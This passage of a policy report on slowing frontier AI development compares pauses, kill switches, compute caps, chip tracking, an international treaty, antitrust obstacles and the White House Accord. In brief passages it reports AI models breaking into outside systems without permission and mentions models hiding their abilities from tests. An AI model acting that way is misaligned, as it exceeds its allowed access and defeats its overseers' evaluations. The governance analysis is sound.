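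Developers could most easily escape a pause by running weak tests or running them late. Even if they all tested honestly, a single false alarm would needlessly stop the whole field. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. Developers could make needless pauses less likely by repeating a failed test before anyone else had to stop, though a dangerous model would then keep running for a little longer.

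A pause also needs a clear definition of "related" work. If one company's model proved good at designing pathogens, it would make sense for the others to check their biology training, but it would be much less clear whether they should stop improving their models' general reasoning, which might have produced the same ability.

### Emergency shutdowns

Tests will miss some dangers, so a government may need to act when a model is already causing harm. Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

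Under a bipartisan House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Lieu, one of the sponsors, wants to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but the definition might also cover a coding agent that deleted a customer's database. Adding a minimum level of damage would bring the definition closer to the sponsors' purpose.

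In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown under kill-switch laws, what they would shut off, and what would justify it. Deciding what to shut off is partly a technical problem. A company might run the same model for hospitals, banks and millions of other customers, when the fault lies in only one group of agents. Shutting down everything would stop those agents but could also hurt patients. It would therefore be useful for officials to have the power to throttle a model, by cutting off its internet access or limiting the number of copies while they investigate.

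The switch works only on computers that the developer controls, and only if somebody notices the trouble in time. It cannot stop a stolen copy or a downloaded open-weight model. A company might also install a switch that satisfied the law but failed in an emergency, so the department would need to hold drills.

Even a perfect off switch would hardly slow AI development. After an incident, a company could fix the fault and resume, and it could train larger models in the meantime. The prospect of a shutdown does give the company some reason to be careful, much as airlines maintain their planes partly because a regulator can ground them.

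### Limits on data centres

A slowdown could take the form of a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose it until Congress passed national safeguards for AI. Unlike a test-based pause, the moratorium would not need an incident to trigger it.

Data centres are an attractive target because they are large and need permits, so officials can easily enforce a ban on building them. Many voters also dislike them for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as noise and electricity bills. CyberScoop describes the November 2026 midterm elections as partly defined by a backlash against AI and data centres.

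A ban on building data centres, though, is a blunt way to slow frontier AI. Suppose that each year the number of chips a company can use doubles and better methods make each chip three times as effective. Together these produce a sixfold gain a year, so a hundredfold gain takes about 2.6 years. If the number of chips stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 4.2 years. That is a real slowdown, but companies could reduce it by putting newer chips into existing buildings or by building abroad. Data centres already under way would also keep adding capacity for a while if the ban exempted them.

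The ban would affect everyone who uses AI, since the same data centers train new models and run existing ones. With fewer chips than they wanted, companies would have to choose between research and customers. They might well protect research and raise prices. A school would then pay more for its AI tutor while companies kept racing to develop more advanced models.

Sanders has also proposed a pause and a ban aimed at advanced AI. These measures would avoid punishing ordinary uses, but a law against superintelligence has to identify it before anyone has built it. Legislators would probably have to restrict something they could measure during development, most obviously the computing power used to train a model.

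### Capping the share that goes to research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Their example is a company that puts 64 percent into such research, 19 percent into serving customers and 4 percent into research that adds no capability. Under a 15 percent cap, it would have to move most of that 64 percent to customers or safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) by a year.

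That is a much longer delay than a 60-day wait would produce, and the company could earn money from the computing power it moved to customers. But a cap on research's share of computing power allows more research as the total grows. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts the company's research computing to less than a quarter of its original level. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to about that level after two years without breaking the rule. Larsen and Dean accept that a year is probably not enough, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

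Lifland and colleagues propose stricter proportions, under which at least 70 percent of a company's computing power might go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results, so it would have little reason to spend its safety budget on a breakthrough that its rivals could read about. Auditors therefore would not have to judge whether each safety project was secretly improving capability. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would make this rule a complete pause.

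*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours a cap on AI R&D compute over a rule that companies use only older models. The cap works immediately, but the rule has more lasting effects, so the best policy would combine them.

### How to check what the chips are doing

Since inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them, Larsen and Dean would have each company record every job its chips run, including how long it took and who started it. People and AI at the company would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The reports could also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless, so that outsiders could see whether it had labeled them honestly.

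A determined company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the record. It could also label capability research as safety research, perhaps without quite lying, since much work serves both purposes. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic procedure could not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent for research, two-fifths more than the law allowed.

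Such records, though imperfect, would also help enforce every other design except one drastic enough to require switching the chips off. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade nearly any restriction by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Even a simple waiting period depends on knowing that the new model isn't already doing research elsewhere.

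The records could also reassure competitors. Rivals may not believe a company that merely says it has slowed down, but an audited report might persuade them to slow down too.

American companies worry most about rivals they can't audit. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead of China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If American companies spent 15 percent of theirs on capability research while Chinese companies spent 64 percent, the Americans would still have about twice as much research computing. But Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the American research computing were split equally among four companies, a single Chinese project would have nearly twice as much as any one of them. The American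 advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed firmer limits in *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. He would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, or to run one at more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies would have to account for their computing power, and controls built into the chips could stop a large cluster from working without a valid licence. Aguirre also wants developers to face stricter liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

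A total like this is easier to check than the purpose of a research project, and no company can get round it just by buying more chips. Better methods are another matter. If researchers find ways to reach the same capability with a third of the computing power each year, a capped run becomes equivalent to one 3 times as large after a year, 9 times as large after two and 27 times as large after three:

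3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

A company could obey a limit of 10²⁷ calculations in the third year and still train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ when the law passed. The same limit would then permit far more capable AI than it did at first.

The factor of three is an assumption. Patel and Han's experiments on small models imply an improvement of about 1.9 times a year, which would make the capped run equivalent to one nearly seven times as large after three years. The rate could be higher if AI systems did much of the research. A cap that covered experiments might slow the discovery of better methods, but a limit on single training runs leaves companies free to run as many smaller ones as they like.

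To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, which would bring more people under the law. If a run at the limit cost $1 billion at first, one at the limit three years later would cost about $37 million, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more companies and some universities could afford that. Regulators who adjusted the cap as evidence came in, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, could at least avoid tightening it faster than they needed to. They would still have to find out about better methods that companies keep secret.

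The campaign group PauseAI wants governments to prepare for a halt even if they don't order one yet. Its proposal, *Building the Pause Button*, relies on the short supply chain for advanced chips. Governments could use that supply chain to track the chips and control large training runs, so that they could stop the runs quickly if necessary. Without that preparation, a government that decided to halt AI in a crisis might spend months finding out who owned the necessary chips.

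Building the ability to pause AI development does not commit anyone to a pause, so people who disagree about pausing could support the same work. Opponents can reply that a government with that ability will be tempted to use it. The ability would also be incomplete for years, because chips already in use lack the controls that new ones would have.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

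The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

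The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring. Outside estimates put the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the treaty would forbid training a new model with even a tenth as much computation.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A small laboratory or a hobbyist could therefore keep up to 16 chips outside these facilities with little risk of exceeding the limit.

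A forbidden training run would be easier to hide than these figures suggest. About 160 such chips could complete one in six months, using no more electricity than a medium-sized office building. Satellites would not detect them. Inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory and account for those already sold, including the restricted ones that have reached China.

The low limit is meant to leave a margin for such failures. A run just above 10²⁴ would produce a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a secret run of 10²⁷ in six months would take about 160,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide than the chips for a smaller run. But the margin shrinks as methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a run at the treaty's limit would match a run of 10²⁷ today.

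Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as training. The treaty would forbid work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, such as methods for training one model on many small, scattered groups of chips. Governments would need other evidence to enforce this, including interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the design, because a few people can develop a better method without many chips. It would also intrude on scientific freedom more than any other part.

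Some countries would refuse to join a treaty limiting AI development. Its members could deny them chips and impose sanctions, and in an extreme case might try to disable a dangerous project. Enforcement could prevent a catastrophe if the danger is real, but it could also lead to a war if a government misjudged what a foreign data centre was doing.

The treaty would sacrifice a great deal of progress. Companies could improve how people use existing models but could not train much better ones, and any cure that depended on such models would have to wait. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sound if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

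### The designs compared

These judgements are rough, and a government could combine several designs. For example, a waiting period with audited records would be harder to evade than a waiting period alone.

| Design | What it limits | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Main way round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | A more capable model finishes training | A federal agency with embedded evaluators | Many small upgrades | Slower research, though sales continue |
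| Capability threshold | Training and deployment without matching safeguards | Test results | A federal agency | Weak tests, or models that hide their abilities | Delay to some models that were safe |
| Coordinated pause | Related research at every participating company | One company's model fails a test | The companies, a shared auditor or a government | Testing late or badly | A false alarm stops everyone |
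| Kill switch | Operation of a dangerous model | Loss of control | The Department of Homeland Security | Copies outside the developer's computers | Customers lose a service they rely on |
| Data-centre moratorium | New construction | The law takes effect | Federal and local officials | Building abroad, or newer chips in old buildings | Dearer AI for everyone |
| Cap on research share | Computing power for capability research | The law takes effect | Outside auditors | Mislabelled research and rented chips | Slower progress, partly offset by sales |
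| Fixed compute cap | Size of training runs and running systems | A system would exceed the cap | Governments, through chip controls | Better methods | Loss of what larger models could do |
| Treaty | Large training runs, groups of chips and some research | The treaty takes effect | A coalition led by the United States and China | Hidden chips and secret research | Most frontier progress, and intrusive inspections |

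## Who should set the pace, and what have they agreed so far?

Someone has to decide where any limit lies, when it begins and when it ends. The main candidates are the AI companies, the US government, state legislatures, an international body and the public. Whoever decides should understand the technology, have good reasons to choose well, answer to the people affected, and be able to stop a company that disobeys. No candidate is strong in all four respects, as these rough judgements show.

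| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The best available | Each gains by being first | Mainly to owners and customers | Only over themselves |
| US government | Growing, but dependent on the companies | Wants safety, but also growth and a lead over China | Elections and courts | Strong at home, with some reach abroad through chips |
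| State legislatures | Limited | Less concerned with the race, though some want the industry's jobs and taxes | Elections in one state | Fines and lawsuits, unless Washington overrides them |
| International body | Would depend on its members | Would depend on its members | Remote from voters | Only what members grant |
| The public | Little about the models, much about their effects | Bears most of the harm and enjoys most of the benefits | Answers to nobody | Only through elected governments |

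So far, American governments have mostly left the decision to the companies.

### A request from five state legislators

On September 3, 2026, nine days before Amodei's essay appeared, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier laboratory to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The laboratories would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The five signatories, legislators from New York, Illinois and California, had sponsored what they consider the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

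Lawmakers rarely ask an industry to write its own rules. These lawmakers said they did so because AI will probably advance faster than governments can act, though they still want state, federal and international action. They didn't specify a pace or a penalty for refusing, so the request depends on the companies' goodwill.

States have more influence than the letter suggests. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that proposed "reverse federalism", which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. The states had legislated first, and a leading company was ready to accept some of their work as a national standard.

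Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's September plan within days, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in agreeing to admit embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). The part of the plan that would slow development, an agreed limit on speed, is still only a proposal.

Events on September 29 showed why the companies' superior knowledge may not be enough. That day, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). People inside the company had seen the danger, but its leaders had reasons to keep going. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion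 from private investors.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Even companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together might break the law by doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and the bakers can't defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread is good for people.

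Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Under the schemes that Alaga and Schuett proposed for coordinated pauses, a company that decides for itself to stop faces little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. A contract among the companies carries the most risk. Hiring the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict what its rivals could sell.

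Anthropic can lawfully postpone its own next model, and has done so until January, but this may only help its competitors. A joint pause would need firm commitments, checks and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed.

The companies might answer that they were protecting the public. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding this way, arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the damages. If a court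 found that a slowdown had made a chatbot subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for a year, their loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

Some chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI. The subscribers face a serious obstacle, because companies can publicly express the same opinion without agreeing to do anything. The case would be much stronger if the companies had signed the framework that the state legislators requested.

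Amodei has asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

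Part of this dispute disappears if we separate safety work from limits on speed. Companies that share a method for detecting a misbehaving model are not restricting what anyone sells, so Altman is probably right that most such work can go ahead. Amodei is right that an agreed limit on speed needs the government's help, and federal guidance would provide only some of it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already reconsidering their advice on collaboration between competitors, and could say when they would tolerate a pause. But their advice would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. A state attorney general could even sue over an agreement that legislators in the same state had requested.

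The simplest solution is for Congress to set the limit. Felstead notes that companies that stop because a statute requires it are not conspiring. A statute would also avoid giving a few powerful companies permission to decide together how much to compete.

### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement that does not restrict speed at all. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control and audit that each company promised to put in place:

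1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly where they involve cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. *An internal checking team.* Another group of employees confirms that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
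3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these commitments into law.

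The four layers address real failures. If employees' warnings reached an independent board committee, executives would find it harder to dismiss them. The promise about break-ins is timely too. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

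But a company could double the speed of its research and still keep every promise in the accord, which sets no level of capability or risk at which it must stop. The auditor need only check that a company's controls work as the company intends, and those controls can still be too weak. If a company decided to check one in every thousand of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it was doing so without asking whether it should check more.

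The accord also lacks enforcement. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the four layers do not require it to publish the auditor's findings. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His approval would not protect the signatories from an antitrust suit if they discussed the pace of AI development at their regular meetings, because only Congress can change the Sherman Act.

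The signatories and officials already disagree about what they have achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view is closer to the administration's policy. In June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a government review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land describes the review as voluntary. At the unveiling of the accord, Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

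Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group is senior enough to coordinate an emergency response. It could also help the government understand frontier models better, but that would not slow AI development while the president opposes a slowdown.

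### Do the leading companies want to protect themselves?

Many critics suspect that AI company leaders want a slowdown because it would preserve their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone.

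EconoTimes lists further advantages for the leading companies. A voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws, such as the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders has proposed. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The leaders could recover some of their spending on existing models, and would have a respectable excuse if progress stalled.

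The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge from the right. It compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so costly that cheap copies never reach the market. Economists call this regulatory capture. The comparison is most persuasive for open-weight models, because their developers often compete with Anthropic by giving away the kind of product it sells, and a government test that blocked risky releases could hurt them most.

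In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that California's frontier AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and limits on the best models that would not apply to companies catching up.

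Whether a slowdown protects the leader therefore depends on its design. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on a capability scale, a follower scores 60, and both would normally improve by 50 percent a year. If a law limits only the leader to 20 percent, after two years the leader will score 144 and the follower 135, so the lead almost vanishes. If the law limits both to 20 percent, the leader stays two-thirds ahead. Compliance costs matter too. An audit that costs $20 million a year is trivial for a company with $40 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $100 million.

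Supporters of pacing also reply that binding rules and outside evaluators would constrain the leaders themselves. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would constrain anyone. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If the company paid evaluators as well as its own staff, they would depend on the company they were judging. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved.

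Amodei modelled his proposal on bank supervision, but Karpf notes that supervisors have power over banks only because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. This is a good objection to the voluntary version of the scheme, but a weaker one to a legal requirement. Under a legal requirement, a public agency could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the companies, and forbid them to join a company they had recently inspected. The agency would still struggle to match the industry's salaries, so its evaluators might know somewhat less than the people they supervised.

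### The leaked bill and the new Congress

On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

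The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe would leave the burden of proof with the government, even though the company would hold most of the evidence. It would also work poorly for recursive self-improvement, where a model might be dangerous mainly because of the successors it could help build. By the time officials could call that danger imminent, the company might already have built a successor.

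However, there is a reasonable case for involving a judge. An official who can stop a model without a judge can also punish a company for its politics, and the government has already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. A law could protect companies by letting officials act at once but requiring them to justify the decision in court within a few weeks.

The outline Amodei published on November 30 had stronger provisions than the leaked bill for licensing evaluators, blocking models and letting states go further. The change suggests public criticism can shift a company's position. It also supports Karpf's warning against letting the industry draft its own regulations, since few people would have known about the weaker version without the leak.

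By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law.

The midterm elections in November may have increased that willingness. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members of both parties preparing for the Congress that convenes in January. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told the magazine that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports. Such a law would make some of the accord's promises compulsory but, like the accord, would not limit the pace of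 development.

Trump would probably veto a bill that set a federal speed limit on AI development. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance to pass lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Unless that many agree or Trump changes his mind, a federal speed limit will have to wait until his term ends in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

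An international body is unlikely to act sooner either. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but no international institution can limit how fast either country develops AI. A new institution would need governments to enforce its decisions. The UN's nuclear inspectors, for example, can report that a country has broken its promises, but other countries have to decide how to respond. Team Human, a public campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is trying to persuade governments to make an international agreement to slow AI.

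### What the public wants

Many Americans share the campaign's basic complaint. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of US adults said that AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent said that it is developing too slowly.

It is less clear what these people want to slow down. Someone who says AI is developing "too fast" may mean recursive self-improvement, chatbots in schools, or layoffs. The question also doesn't mention any downsides, so the answers don't show how many of the 64 percent would still want a slowdown if it delayed a new medicine or helped China.

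Other polls cover danger and regulation. Our World in Data reports that 73 percent of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That total includes both the mildly worried and the terrified. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI. Trump and Sanders could both claim those people as supporters, because an auditor and a ban on superintelligence are both guardrails of a kind.

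In the same poll, 74 percent of respondents said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies. This distrust is a strong reason not to let those leaders set the pace by private agreement, even a cautious one. But it is not a reason to trust the government instead, and a poll about confidence in Congress might be just as discouraging.

Polls can't establish how dangerous AI is, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it. But choosing a pace also means deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and the public has as much right to an opinion on that as any researcher. Elected officials could learn more about that opinion by asking about a specific tradeoff, such as whether people would accept a two-year delay in more capable AI if it also delayed some medical treatments by two years. They could then ask again on the assumption that China would not slow down.
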